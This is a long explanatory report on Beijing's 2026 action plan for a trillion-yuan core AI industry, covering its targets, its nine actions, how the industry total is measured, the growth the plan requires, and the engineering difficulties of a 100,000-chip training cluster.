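# Beijing's 2026 plan for a trillion-yuan AI industry

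## What Beijing announced in January 2026

On 5 January 2026, Beijing's city government published the Action Plan for Building an AI Innovation Highland (sometimes translated as "Innovation Hub"). Its main goal is to expand the city's core AI industry from roughly 450 billion yuan to more than 1 trillion yuan (about 142.5 billion US dollars) in about two years. "Core AI industry" is a Chinese statistical category for firms whose main business is AI products and services, though its exact boundary varies between sources. Yang Xiuling, director of the Beijing Municipal Commission of Development and Reform, the city's economic planning department, presented the plan's targets at a conference that the city called Beijing's "first AI meeting" of 2026, as Wang (2026) reported in the newspaper *China City News*.

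The plan covers only the city of Beijing, but some outlets took "Beijing" to mean China's central government, as it often does in news reports. *Beijing targets trillion-yuan AI industry within two years under new action plan* (2026), the English report by the state news agency Xinhua, was clearly about the capital. A day later, Associated Press of Pakistan's *China targets $142.5 billion AI industry within 02 years*, credited jointly to the Emirati agency WAM, repeated the story almost word for word but made "The People's Republic of China" the subject of the opening sentence. That sentence still mentions the capital city's aim to become a global AI hub.

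This mistake changes the meaning of the goal, because the national industry is already larger than 1 trillion yuan, and a national target of that size would mean shrinking it. A senior official at the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology put the industry above 1.2 trillion yuan in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry tops 1.2 trillion yuan* (2026). Eight central departments issued a national AI plan in the same month, which probably added to the confusion. According to Science and Technology Daily's *China Sets Date for AI-Industry Integration* (2026), that plan covers AI in manufacturing and a guaranteed supply of core AI technologies by 2027.

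The official text of the plan is hard to find, and most public accounts are summaries. The city's English website presents it as an infographic, the Beijing Municipal Government's *A Visual Guide to Beijing's Action Plan* (2026), and the press relied on what Yang told the conference. As a result, the targets are public in some detail, but information about the measures behind them is fragmentary.

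### The targets

Yang's list has eight items that someone could check, at least in principle, in two years' time.

| Target | Starting point that the city gave | In Xinhua's English report? |
|---|---|---|
| Core AI industry above 1 trillion yuan | About 450 billion yuan | Yes |
| A cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made AI chips | None | Yes |
| Basic self-sufficiency in computing | None | No |
| At least 100 petabytes of new high-quality data | None | Only in general terms |
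| At least 100 benchmark applications | None | Only in general terms |
| Industry investment funds of at least 200 billion yuan | None | Only in general terms |
| At least 10 new stock market listings | Nearly 60 listed companies | Yes |
| At least 20 new unicorns | About 40 unicorns | Yes |

An AI chip is a processor built for AI calculations, and Chinese officials count these chips as "cards". A cluster is a large number of AI chips connected by a fast network so that they can work on one job, such as training a single model. A petabyte is a million gigabytes. A unicorn is an unlisted company valued at 1 billion US dollars or more, so a unicorn that sells shares on a stock exchange moves from the count of unicorns to the count of listed companies. Officials describe the trillion yuan as the industry's "scale". This is a looser measure than value added, which is output minus the inputs bought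 from other businesses, and which adds up to GDP across the economy.

Several of the targets are loosely worded. Yang spoke of "about" two years, while the English report has "within two years". Neither version includes a calendar date, but two years from the announcement would end in January 2028. The Chinese wording describes the cluster as "of the hundred-thousand-card class", which is vaguer than the English version's "over 100,000 chips". The goal for computing is "basic" self-sufficiency. The 200 billion yuan is the combined size of investment funds "of various kinds" that the city hopes to gather, and much of it need not be the city's own money. Chinese governments often raise such sums through guidance funds, which are state-backed investment funds set up to draw private money into chosen industries.

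Readers of only Xinhua's English report missed half of the list. The report mentioned data, applications and long-term capital without giving figures, and left out self-sufficiency in computing. The most serious omission is the 200 billion yuan, the only target for money going into the industry. Without it, the plan looks like a forecast of how many companies will succeed.

Yang also named goals without numbers: a marked rise in original work on AI theory and core technology, more first-of-their-kind results, and a world-leading position in AI for science and in robots. These will be much harder to check than a count of listed companies.

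The city cites its companies and researchers as evidence of a strong starting position. Beijing had more than 2,500 AI companies in 2025, about half of the national total, according to Development and Reform Commission figures that Wang cites. That is consistent with the roughly 5,300 companies Xinhua reported nationwide in September 2025. The city also counted 15,000 AI scholars, 30 percent of China's total, and 148 researchers on AI 2000, a ranking of the world's most influential AI researchers, or more than 40 percent of the Chinese names on the list. Its best-known consumer product was Doubao, a chatbot app with over 172 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025.

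### The nine actions

The plan divides the work into nine "actions", each for a stage or field of the AI industry. Wang names all nine, but readers have to infer what they contain from the comments of Wang's interviewees and from what the city has done since.

The research action covers basic theory and core technology. In July 2026, at a press conference on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision), city officials reviewed the first half-year of the nine actions. According to Beijing Fabu's *新政加持！北京智能体发展跑出“加速度* (2026), a report from the city's official news account, they pointed to new algorithms from Beijing, such as second-order optimisers, which use the curvature of a model's error as well as its slope to adjust the model in training. They also pointed to new models from the Beijing companies Zhipu and Moonshot AI. It is hard to tell how much of this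 the plan brought about, since both companies were building models well before January.

The name of the computing action translates roughly as "strengthening the foundations of an independent AI computing ecosystem". It covers the cluster, the self-sufficiency target and software. Pan Pengdan, secretary-general of the data intelligence committee of the China Information Association, told Wang that the plan includes work on the performance of FlagOS, an open-source software layer for running AI models on chips from different makers. Without such a layer, engineers must adapt a model separately for each maker's chips. China Policy's *Beijing is stepping up AI hub ambitions* describes an earlier municipal computing plan, for 2024 to 2027, that also aimed at greater self-sufficiency. In July 2026, the officials at the press conference acknowledged that high-performance computing was still in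 short supply.

Engineers measure computing capacity in petaflops, which Chinese sources abbreviate as "P". One petaflops is a thousand trillion calculations a second, and 1,000 petaflops make one exaflops. A supernode is a group of AI chips wired together so tightly that software can treat them as one large machine. Several supernodes can form a cluster.

The data action aims for the 100 petabytes. Pan expected it to create business for firms that build datasets, develop secure ways of exchanging data or sell data services. Beijing already had some of the institutions. Beijing Youth Daily's *北京何以打造“人工智能第一城”* (2026), a survey of the city's AI policies, mentions the country's first training base for AI data and a regulatory sandbox for training data, where firms try out new practices under a regulator's supervision. The city also encourages internet platforms to supply data with sensitive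 details removed, and supports its paid use by companies and research institutes.

The applications action is meant to spread AI to "all domains", with the 100 benchmark applications as examples for others to copy. Chen Xuechao, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, suggested to Wang that robots could inspect railway stations and tunnels, look after elderly people who cannot care for themselves, and guide tourists. These were Chen's ideas, not commitments by the city. When an application runs on a large model, the provider usually charges by the token, a small piece of text or other data that the model reads or writes.

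The plan has a separate action for "AI for science", the use of AI in research itself, for instance to search for new materials or drugs. Pan took this to mean support for smart instruments and laboratories. Beijing Municipal Government's later *Interpretation of Implementation Plan of Beijing for Accelerating AI-Empowered Scientific Research (2026–2028)* (2026) lists 18 tasks, including autonomous laboratories, upgrades to large research facilities and instruments, and AI agents for scientists.

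Another action covers the "full chain" of embodied AI (AI that controls a physical body, usually a robot), from components to finished machines. Liu Botao, who runs the Beijing research centre of the robot maker Galileo (Tianjin) Technology, told Wang that companies should respond by investing more in core components and in a Chinese-controlled operating system for robots. Chen spoke of a pilot production platform for humanoid robots and of factories where robots make robots. The city had adopted a three-year plan for embodied AI in 2025, as it had for AI for science, so the January plan brought together work already under way.

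The innovation ecosystem action covers the conditions in which companies grow. Xinhua mentions measures to attract top talent and mobilise long-term capital. The targets for funds, listings and unicorns are presumably part of this action.

A separate action covers open source, which means publishing a program or a model so that others can download and adapt it. Beijing companies already do this with some of their best work. In July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Beijing Daily's *北京缘何成为AI创新之源？* (2026) calls it the largest open-source model in the world. In the same article, Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute founded by the city in 2018, argued that a technology with such wide effects can reach its full power only if it is open. The city's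 own contribution is more modest. At a technology forum in March, the organisers announced version 2.0 of FlagOS and inaugurated an open-source alliance in Zhongguancun, the city's technology district, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *'AI Theme Day' Starts as Part of 2026 ZGC Forum Annual Conference* (2026).

There is less to report about the action on safety governance than about the others. Its Chinese name includes the word for escorting a convoy, and Chen grouped it with the applications action as a sign of where commercial use was heading. None of Yang's numerical targets concerns safety. In any case, the main check on products is model filing, a national procedure in which Chinese regulators review and record a generative AI service before the provider offers it to the public.

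### The two earlier city plans

Most of these measures have precedents. Beijing Municipal Government's *Implementation Plan for Accelerating Development of a Globally Influential Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2023) covered 2023 to 2025 and had 16 tasks. They included Chinese chips for training models and for low-power devices, public computing centres, the release of government data, open-source platforms, and help for unicorns and companies preparing to list on the stock market. For safety, the city planned to encourage companies to file safety assessments and to set up expert review of high-risk research. The plan also included a few concrete projects, such as an "Urban Brain 2.0" for Haidian, the university and technology district, and a larger zone for self-driving cars.

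The English version of that plan contains no figures. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's drafting note, *关于《北京市加快建设具有全球影响力的人工智能创新策源地实施方案（2023-2025年）》的起草说明*, gives 300 billion yuan for the core industry by 2025, with continued growth of more than 10 percent, and over 1 trillion yuan for the wider group of industries that AI stimulates. The final numbers may differ from those in the draft, but the trillion-yuan figure was already in use by 2023 for the wider group. In 2026 the city applied it to the core industry alone, a far more demanding goal.

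In July 2024 four city bodies, including the Development and Reform Commission, followed with a plan for applying AI, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024). The plan centred on five benchmark projects, in robotics, education, healthcare, culture and transport. In healthcare, the city intended to build a "Beijing Doctor" platform on a large model, with a library of labelled medical data and tools for online consultation, prescriptions and chronic illness. The plan also named ten pilot fields, including scientific research, courts, finance, the power grid and the automated review of online content. By the end of 2025 the city hoped to have three to five advanced foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build), 100 good models for particular industries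 and 1,000 success stories.

The 100 benchmark applications are probably smaller individually than the five earlier benchmark projects, so the change from five to 100 is probably not a twentyfold expansion. The earlier projects were citywide and backed by several departments, while an "application" could be a single product in a single hospital.

### How binding an action plan is

In Chinese government, an action plan is an administrative document that turns a broad policy into tasks for the next few years. It is not a law, and companies are not required to follow it. A five-year plan ranks higher. The city's legislature, the people's congress, approved the outline for 2021 to 2025, Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十四个五年规划和二〇三五年远景目标纲要* (2021), in January 2021. The departments drew up the 2024 "AI+" plan themselves.

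Firms cannot be in breach of an action plan, but it carries more weight inside the administration, where an official can get into trouble over a neglected task. In CSET's translation, the 2024 plan lists a "responsible work unit" after each task, such as the education commission for AI in schools, the high court for a judicial model, and the propaganda department and the tourism bureau for culture. The city would choose one team for each benchmark project and up to three for each pilot by open competition, and pay part of the investment, up to 50 million yuan. For ordinary commercial uses, it offered companies vouchers to spend on access to models. Districts then write their own plans to carry out the city's. Shijingshan District Government's *石景山区促进人工智能大模型产业发展行动计划（2024—2025年）*, a draft from the west of Beijing, puts the 2023 city plan into effect with itemised task lists, supervision and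 evaluation.

It is less clear whether anyone is accountable for reaching a trillion yuan. Chinese planners distinguish "binding" targets, which the government undertakes to meet, from "expected" ones, which depend mainly on what companies and markets do. The Beijing Municipal Government's digital economy plan for 2026 to 2030, *北京市“十五五”时期数字经济发展规划*, labels its indicators this way. The target for the energy efficiency of existing data centres is binding. Growth of about 8 percent a year in the digital economy's value added is only expected, as is a rise from 5 million to 20 million tokens per kilowatt-hour of electricity. A trillion-yuan industry depends on private companies' sales, so the goal resembles an expected target. Wang's use of a verb meaning "strive to" also suggests this.

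The city has since repeated the trillion-yuan figure with a longer deadline. Its five-year outline for 2026 to 2030 calls for AI to become a new trillion-yuan industrial cluster. In September 2026, an official of the economy and information technology bureau said in Beijing News' *北京发布“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划和数字经济发展规划* (2026) that they hoped AI and green industries would each reach that size in the same period. An industrial cluster may include more than the core industry, in which case the outline's goal is compatible with Yang's. If it does not, the outline, which ranks higher, allows until 2030 for what Yang promised in about two years. For 2026 alone, the city set a much lower target, as the title of Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Strives to Grow AI Industry Scale to over 550 Billion Yuan* (2026) indicates.

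## How the trillion yuan is counted and how much growth it needs

The trillion yuan is the amount of business Beijing hopes its core AI industry will do in a year, compared with about 450 billion yuan in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from a white paper on the city's AI industry published in late November 2025. According to China Daily (2025), the white paper put the industry at 215.22 billion yuan in the first half of that year, up 25.3 percent on a year earlier, and forecast that it would pass 450 billion by the end of December.

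City bodies have since repeated the number under different names. China Daily called it "industrial output". In June 2026 the city's science and technology commission gave it to Beijing Youth Daily as the "industry scale". In July the hosts of a city AI contest called it the scale of the "core" AI industry, according to Beijing Daily's *北京AI核心产业规模超4500亿元 AI创新大赛启动* (2026). None of these accounts explains which companies the city counted, or how it counted companies that sell both AI and other things.

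### Which companies belong to the core industry

Peng, Peng and Chen (2022), in *人工智能统计与核算问题研究*, found no uniform standard for measuring AI in China or abroad. They argued that AI is hard to measure partly because it always depends on a carrier, such as a phone, a car or a payment system. They proposed dividing AI into foundations, products and applications, and measuring it in a satellite account, a supplementary set of tables that regroups figures from the national accounts around one theme.

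The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's guide to AI standards, *国家人工智能产业综合标准化体系建设指南（2024版）* (2024), divides the industry into four layers: computing power, algorithms and data; the frameworks developers use to build models; the models; and applications in particular industries. These layers describe the technology but do not determine whether a given company is an AI company. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the ministry, has led the drafting of two industry standards, one on defining the AI sector and one on identifying AI companies, according to China Daily's *AI industry surpasses 1.2t yuan in '25* (2026). Beijing set its target before the China Daily report appeared in August 2026 and may have had no common rule for what to count.

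*Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*, a 2026 conference paper by Zhu, Geng and He, gives the most detailed public method. Geng works at the research institute of the National Bureau of Statistics, and the other two at a university in Zhejiang province. They separate a core industry, which makes AI products and services, from an application industry, which uses them. Only the core is counted for now. The core has four parts: computing power, data services, algorithms and models, and "intelligent terminals" such as robots and drones.

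Zhu and colleagues start with China's standard classification of industries to find the companies. They count every company in the classes that they judge to belong entirely to the core. For the remaining companies, they search the description of each firm's main business for 110 keywords, and then government departments confirm or reject the candidates. Some keywords are specific, such as "deep neural networks", but others, such as "computer", "database" and "blockchain", would catch many firms that have little to do with AI, so the count depends heavily on the officials who check the list.

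The classes that count in full are broad too. The paper's appendix, a catalogue for Zhejiang, includes chip manufacturing, complete computers, internet access, online games, financial information, 3D printers and internet platforms for everyday services. A food-delivery platform seems to fit the last class, so all its revenue would count as AI revenue. The method doesn't divide the revenue of a mixed company. A bank with a thousand AI engineers would be excluded because its main business is banking.

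Beijing cannot be using such a wide catalogue. The city's information and software services produced 998 billion yuan of value added in the first nine months of 2026, and their revenue must have been higher. An AI total of 450 billion yuan for a whole year can cover only part of that sector. The city more likely works from a list of companies, since officials tend to report the total alongside the number of core firms, which was more than 2,500 for 2025. The average is about 180 million yuan per firm, close to the national average of about 190 million, which is weak evidence that the two lists follow similar rules.

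The total depends heavily on how the city counts companies that sell both AI and other products, such as ByteDance, the Beijing company behind the Doubao chatbot. ByteDance earns most of its money from advertising and online sales on its video apps, where AI selects the videos but is not what customers pay for. Its revenue could exceed that of the rest of the list combined if the city counted all of it, while counting only the AI products would have meant estimating their share. The city has not explained which it did, or whether the total includes a Beijing company's sales through subsidiaries elsewhere in China.

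### Revenue or value added

The total is almost certainly closer to revenue than to value added. Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) used the word "revenue" when reporting growth in the segments that make up CAICT's national total. Zhu and colleagues also measured the industry by operating revenue when they tried their method on an unnamed region.

For Beijing the evidence is indirect. The city's five-year outline for 2026 to 2030, *北京市国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), also uses the word "scale" in its target for new-generation information technology, which is to exceed 7 trillion yuan by 2030. Beijing's entire GDP only recently passed 5 trillion yuan, and at the outline's expected annual growth of 4.5 to 5 percent it would still be below 7 trillion in 2030, before inflation. An industry's value added cannot exceed the city's GDP, so "scale" must mean something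 else there. City planners also use the term "value added" when they mean it. Their September 2026 plan for advanced industries, *北京市“十五五”时期高精尖产业发展规划* (2026), aims to raise the value added of those industries from 34.6 to 40 percent of GDP.

The difference matters because revenue counts the same work more than once. Suppose a Beijing chip designer sells chips to a data centre for 100 million yuan. The data centre rents computing to a model developer for 160 million, and the developer sells its services for 240 million. The three companies' revenue totals 500 million yuan, but their combined value added is at most 240 million.

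A revenue total can therefore grow when companies in the city buy more from each other. If a Beijing data centre replaces American chips with chips from a Beijing designer, the city's AI total rises, even if the final customers pay no more than before. Meeting the plan's target of basic self-sufficiency in computing would help the city towards its trillion yuan in this way. Because the total includes sales between companies, a trillion yuan of "scale" would not add a trillion yuan to Beijing's economy.

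### Beijing, Shanghai and the national total

The national total is CAICT's own estimate. CAICT's *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) gives more than 900 billion yuan for 2024, up 24 percent, and an expected total above 1.2 trillion for 2025. CAICT later put 2025 growth at 40 percent, China Daily reported in August. A 40 percent increase on 900 billion would bring the total to 1.26 trillion, so "over 1.2 trillion" is probably a cautious rounding.

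CAICT's figures are at least consistent with one another. In 2025, applications made up 55 percent of the total and grew 22 percent, the foundation segment made up 38 percent and grew 59 percent, and models and frameworks made up 7 percent and grew 189 percent. Together, these give 40 percent growth for the total. The same calculation for 2024, using that year's growth rates and shares worked back from 2025, gives the published 24 percent, so CAICT probably defined the industry the same way in both years.

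But that boundary may differ from the one in Zhu and colleagues' paper. More than half of CAICT's "core" industry is in a segment called applications, while Zhu and colleagues leave the general use of AI in other industries for later. Their method would count some of CAICT's application companies as makers of AI products, but it is unclear how many.

Ministry officials have repeated the 1.2 trillion yuan figure all year. A vice minister gave it as an expected figure in January, according to Xinhua's *China home to over 6,000 AI firms in 2025* (2026). The minister, Li Lecheng, gave it as the result for 2025 in March, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). On 2 December 2026, Wei Wei, head of the ministry's science and technology department, again said that the industry had passed 1.2 trillion yuan, Xinhua reported. The figure rose from 171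 billion dollars in January to 179 billion in December only because the yuan had strengthened.

The total seems to be updated once a year, and officials quote the last one until then, so an unchanged figure in 2026 doesn't mean the industry stopped growing. The same thing happened a year earlier, when the think tank CCID, in *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁* (2026), cited the ministry for a core industry of more than 900 billion yuan "as of September 2025", although that was CAICT's total for 2024. The number of companies changes more often, and rose from 5,300 in September 2025 to 6,600 in June 2026.

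Beijing's share of the national industry is smaller than the city has claimed. In *Beijing Developed into "Top AI City"* (2025), the municipal government reported 2,400 AI companies and a core industry of nearly 350 billion yuan for 2024, and described both as half of the national total. But 350 billion is at most 39 percent of CAICT's national figure of 900 billion. For 2025, Beijing's share is 37.5 percent if the national total was 1.2 trillion yuan, or about 36 percent if it was 1.26 trillion. Beijing's 2,500 companies are about 40 percent of the 6,200 that Li counted nationwide.

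The claim may be based on an old national figure. CAICT's growth rate for 2024 implies a national total of about 730 billion yuan for 2023, and Beijing's 350 billion is close to half of that. The city may also have used a different national estimate, or defined the AI industry more broadly than CAICT does.

Shanghai's figure is harder to reconcile with Beijing's description of itself as the "Top AI City". On 6 January 2026, a day after Beijing announced its plan, the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization put the city's AI industry at more than 550 billion yuan for 2025, up more than 30 percent, according to The Paper's *Shanghai AI sector generates an estimate of over $78 billion in 2025* (2026). On these numbers, Shanghai's industry is 100 billion yuan larger than Beijing's.

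Together, Beijing and Shanghai would have a trillion yuan, about four-fifths of the national industry. That share is hard to believe, because it leaves only a fifth for the rest of China, including Guangdong, home to Huawei and Tencent, and Zhejiang, home to Alibaba. CAICT attributes "more than 80 percent" of the industry to Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shandong combined.

The numbers for 2024 look even stranger. Shanghai's growth rate implies a total of roughly 420 billion yuan for that year. With Beijing's 350 billion, that leaves about 130 billion for the rest of the country, which would have had to double in 2025 to produce the national total. Shanghai probably counts more kinds of company than CAICT does, since its announcement concerned the "artificial intelligence industry", without the word "core". Neither the ranking of the two cities nor their shares of the national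 total can be trusted until the counts follow the same rules.

### The growth that a trillion requires

Whatever the city counts as part of the AI industry, the calculation is the same as long as that definition stays fixed. The total has to rise from 450 billion to 1,000 billion yuan, a factor of 2.22. Doing so in two years at a steady rate requires growth of about 49 percent a year, because the square root of 2.22 is about 1.49.

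The industry grew by about 29 percent from 2024 to 2025. The exact rate is uncertain because the city gives "nearly" 350 billion yuan for 2024 and "over" 450 billion for 2025. Such rounding has less effect on the growth needed, which would fall only from 49 to 47 percent if the true total for 2025 was 460 billion.

The table shows where different growth rates lead from a base of 450 billion.

| Annual growth | Total in 2026 (billion yuan) | Total in 2027 (billion yuan) | First year at or above 1 trillion |
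|---|---|---|---|
| 22 percent, the rate implied by the city's goal for 2026 | 550 | 672 | 2029 |
| 25 percent, Beijing's rate in the first half of 2025 | 564 | 707 | 2029 |
| 29 percent, Beijing's rate for 2025 | 579 | 744 | 2029 |
| 40 percent, the national rate for 2025 | 630 | 882 | 2028 |
| 49 percent, the rate that the plan requires | 671 | 1,000 | 2027 |

At its 2025 growth rate, Beijing would fall about a quarter short of the target in 2027, and even the national growth rate would not be enough. The natural year to test is 2027 because the deadline is "about two years" from January 2026. If the city used the 2028 total instead, it would need to grow about 31 percent a year, only slightly above its 2025 rate.

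Growth picked up somewhat in 2025. The white paper's growth rate puts the first half of 2024 at about 172 billion yuan, which leaves about 178 billion for the second half. For 2025 to reach 450 billion, its second half had to bring in about 235 billion, 32 percent more than a year earlier, compared with growth of only a quarter in the first half. But the 2025 total was still a forecast when the white paper appeared in November, and 32 percent is well below the 49 percent annual growth needed to reach a trillion.

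Outside growth forecasts are also all lower than the plan requires. In CCID's survey, three market research firms expect the Chinese AI market to grow by 30.6, 41.8 and 47.1 percent a year, over periods that start in 2025 and end between 2030 and 2035. The comparison is rough because the firms forecast the size of a market, while the plan counts the revenue of a list of companies.

Parts of the industry could grow very fast. Nationally, the models and frameworks segment almost tripled in 2025, and Beijing is strong in models. But that segment is small, so Beijing would also need the larger foundation and applications segments to grow very fast. The foundation segment, which includes computing power, contributed about half of the national growth, and applications contributed about a third.

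If Beijing's AI industry reached a trillion yuan in 2027 and kept its 37.5 percent share of the national total, the national industry would have to be worth about 2.7 trillion yuan. Otherwise, Beijing would have to take a much larger share from other regions, although its industry grew more slowly than the country's in 2025.

### The much lower goal for 2026

In March, Beijing Municipal Government published a goal of more than 550 billion yuan for 2026, which is too low to fit a two-year path to a trillion. It implies growth of 22 percent, less than in 2025. If the city only just met this goal, its AI industry would have to grow by 82 percent in 2027 to reach a trillion yuan.

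The two goals probably measure the same thing, although the 550 billion is for the "AI industry scale" and the trillion is for the "core" industry. The city has used both labels for the same 450 billion. If the "AI industry" were wider than the core, the core would be worth less than 550 billion and even further from a trillion. The gap would shrink only if the 550 billion were a narrower measure, and nothing in the wording suggests that it is.

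A more likely explanation is that the goals serve different purposes. The city will have to report on its 2026 goal within about a year, and "over 550 billion" is a minimum it can expect to beat. The action plan is meant to motivate people, and a round trillion does that better than 744 billion. The city has set low goals for AI before. The Beijing Municipal Science and Technology Commission's 2023 draft plan aimed for a core industry of 300 billion yuan by 2025, and the city now reports 50 percent more than that. A result well above 550 billion in 2026 would therefore not be very surprising, but steady growth to a trillion would require about 670 billion that year.

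The city may also expect most of the growth to come late. Data centres take time to build, and companies may develop products for a year or more before they earn much from them. But growth of 82 percent in a single year would be almost three times the 2025 rate, and the city has published no yearly path that would explain it.

Finally, the city could change which companies it counts as core. Moving a company into the core from the wider group of industries that AI stimulates would raise the core total even if the company sold nothing more. CAICT's new standards could move companies in either direction if the city adopts them. There is no sign that Beijing plans to reach its target by reclassifying companies, but it has not published its list, so outsiders could not easily tell real growth from a longer list. The simplest safeguard would be for the city to restate its 2025 figure under the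 new rules.

### Whether the two-year date still stands

The city's people's congress approved the five-year outline, which sets a later deadline of 2030, on 29 January 2026, just over three weeks after the action plan came out. The September plan for advanced industries turns the outline's goal into an indicator, under which Beijing should go from three trillion-yuan clusters in 2025 to five in 2030. The two additions are evidently AI and the green industries, which the outline groups as "emerging pillar" industries. Planners classed the indicator as expected, not binding.

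The AI chapter of the September plan covers Chinese computing architectures, world models (models that simulate how physical surroundings change), agents and "token factories", which produce and distribute tokens on a large scale. It contains no figure in yuan and no date in 2027 or 2028. Beijing Youth Daily's June survey of the city's AI policies describes the nine actions of the January plan but cites the outline for the trillion-yuan figure.

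The city does not appear to have withdrawn the two-year deadline, and the two deadlines are not strictly contradictory, since the industry could reach a trillion yuan in 2027 and still meet the 2030 target, provided it does not shrink. But the later deadline fits the city's other numbers much better. Growing from 450 billion in 2025 to a trillion in 2030 requires about 17 percent a year. If the city meets its goal of 550 billion for 2026, the industry needs to grow only 16 percent a year after that. If it kept growing at the 22 percent that the goal implies, it would reach a trillion in 2029.

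The two-year date is therefore best read as an ambition that formally still stands, while the city's later planning documents work towards 2030.

### What the statistics for 2026 can show

As of early December 2026, the latest public total for Beijing's AI industry seems to be the one for 2025. But the city's statistics bureau publishes figures for related industries during the year, which measure value added in the proper sense.

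*北京：319款大模型完成备案，AI推动多行业较快增长* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) gives the bureau's figures for the first nine months. Value added in information transmission, software and information technology services rose 8.4 percent to 998 billion yuan. The core industries of the digital economy grew 9.7 percent at current prices, and the digital economy as a whole 7.7 percent. The bureau's spokesman, Zhu Yannan, named chip design, data processing and storage, and internet data services as fast-growing fields, and linked them to demand for computing and storage. The report gives no growth rates for these fields.

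Some parts of manufacturing grew much faster. Value added in chip manufacturing rose 130 percent in the first ten months, according to Beijing Youth Daily's *前十月北京总体经济运行平稳* (2026), and electronics manufacturing as a whole rose 45.4 percent. The bureau attributed the rise in chip manufacturing to strong demand for memory, but did not separate demand for AI data centres from demand for phones and ordinary computers. Beijing's factories produced only 21.8 percent more chips, so most of the gain came from higher value added per chip.

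It is also unclear whether Beijing counts memory makers as part of its core AI industry. Zhejiang's catalogue would include them, because it counts chip manufacturing in full. If Beijing does the same, the memory boom alone could lift the 2026 total well above 550 billion yuan, but the boom would add little if the city counts only makers of AI chips.

Investment figures point to more growth later. Spending on equipment rose 21.7 percent in the first ten months, and the bureau mentioned continued investment in computing equipment. These purchases are a cost to the buyer, and they enter the AI total only when a Beijing AI company sells the equipment or rents out the computing. Output rose 170 percent for service robots and 45.3 percent for industrial robots, measured in machines rather than in yuan.

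Software and information services are probably the better guide, since most of the city's model developers are in that sector. AI could still be booming despite the sector's 8.4 percent growth, because a small part of a sector can grow quickly while the rest does not grow. In 2025, for example, the city reported 11 percent growth for software and information technology services and about 29 percent for AI.

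To grow by 49 percent in 2026, the AI industry would need about 220 billion yuan of extra revenue. If half of this was value added, and all of it arose in software and information services, AI would have to contribute about 110 billion yuan of new value added. At the rate of the first nine months, the whole sector's value added was on course to grow by only about 100 billion yuan over the year.

On the same assumptions, growth to 550 billion would account for about half of the sector's increase. The calculation doesn't rule out 49 percent growth, because hardware companies could supply part of it and the true ratio of value added to revenue is unknown. But it suggests that the lower goal is much closer to how the city's economy was performing in 2026.

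## The cluster of 100,000 Chinese-made chips

A cluster of chips is easier to check than an industry total because people can visit it. Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker also known as Dawning, put the first all-Chinese cluster of 100,000 AI chips into use in July 2026. It is in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province, about 600 kilometres south of Beijing. As of early December 2026, Beijing does not appear to have announced its own cluster of that size.

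### How a cluster trains one model

In each round of training, the model predicts each next token in a large batch of text, and the software measures the errors and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce them. The largest models do not fit into one chip's memory, and a single chip would take thousands of years to train them, so engineers split the work among many chips.

Tianyi Cloud, the cloud business of China Telecom, published the settings it used to train Llama 3.1 405B on 1,152 Huawei Ascend chips. This open model from the American company Meta has 405 billion parameters. The engineers split the model into 18 successive stages and divided the calculations in each stage among eight chips, so one copy of the model occupied 144 chips. The cluster held eight copies, each processing different text.

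The chips then exchange partial results over the network. The eight chips in a stage do this many times in every round, because each has only part of the result. Each stage also passes its output to the next. At the end of the round, the copies average the changes they have calculated, so that all start the next round with the same parameters. No copy can start that round until the slowest one has finished.

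The cluster periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, recording the model's parameters and the state of the training. When a chip or a cable fails, the control software stops the job, swaps the faulty machine for a spare, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since it was saved. *云化的智算中心万卡集群创新与实践*, a paper on a cluster of 18,432 Chinese chips, reports that a better storage protocol halved the time needed to resume from a checkpoint.

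### Why 100,000 chips are harder than 10,000

Li Bin, a senior vice-president of Sugon, warned that going from 10,000 chips to 100,000 takes more than multiplying by ten. The hardest part, Li told the *China Securities Journal*, is getting the performance that the extra chips should bring, since one weak link slows the whole system. Li's comments appear in Yang Jie's *探访国家超算互联网核心节点* (2026), a report on a visit to Zhengzhou.

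Chip failures are the easiest difficulty to quantify. Suppose, for illustration, that each chip fails once in five years. A cluster of 10,000 chips then has a failure every 4.4 hours, and a cluster of 100,000 has one about every 26 minutes. Suppose also that the cluster saves a checkpoint every ten minutes and needs five minutes to restart. Each failure then takes up ten minutes on average, five to repeat lost work and five to restart. The smaller cluster would lose about 4 percent of its time to failures, and the larger one almost a third.

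Parts other than chips also fail. Sugon's cluster has 3 billion electronic components and more than 1,600 kilometres of cable, according to People's Daily's *首个全国产10万卡人工智能超集群正式投用 “超级大脑”运转起来* (2026). The designers required every circuit board to be about ten times as reliable as those in general-purpose computers.

Even if nothing broke, the amount of work in each round would limit how many chips could be kept busy. Tianyi Cloud used 2,048 passages of text per round, or 256 for each of its eight copies of the model. Each copy was split into 18 stages, like an assembly line. Filling and emptying the line takes 17 extra steps, so each stage was busy for 256 of 273 steps, or 94 percent of the time. If engineers spread the same round over 100,000 chips, there would be about 694 copies with three passages each, and each stage would be busy for three of 20 steps, or 15 percent of the time. Engineers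 can put more text into each round, but beyond a certain point the extra text improves the model very little. They can also split the model into fewer stages, but then more chips have to share each stage and constantly exchange results.

The network becomes a bigger obstacle for a similar reason. At the speed Tianyi Cloud reported, one round took about two minutes. On 100,000 chips, each working at the same speed, it would take about 1.4 seconds. The 18,432-chip cluster could average results at 35 gigabytes a second. At that rate, with two bytes per parameter, averaging the copies of Llama would take about 0.16 seconds, which is negligible in a two-minute round but more than a tenth of a 1.4-second round.

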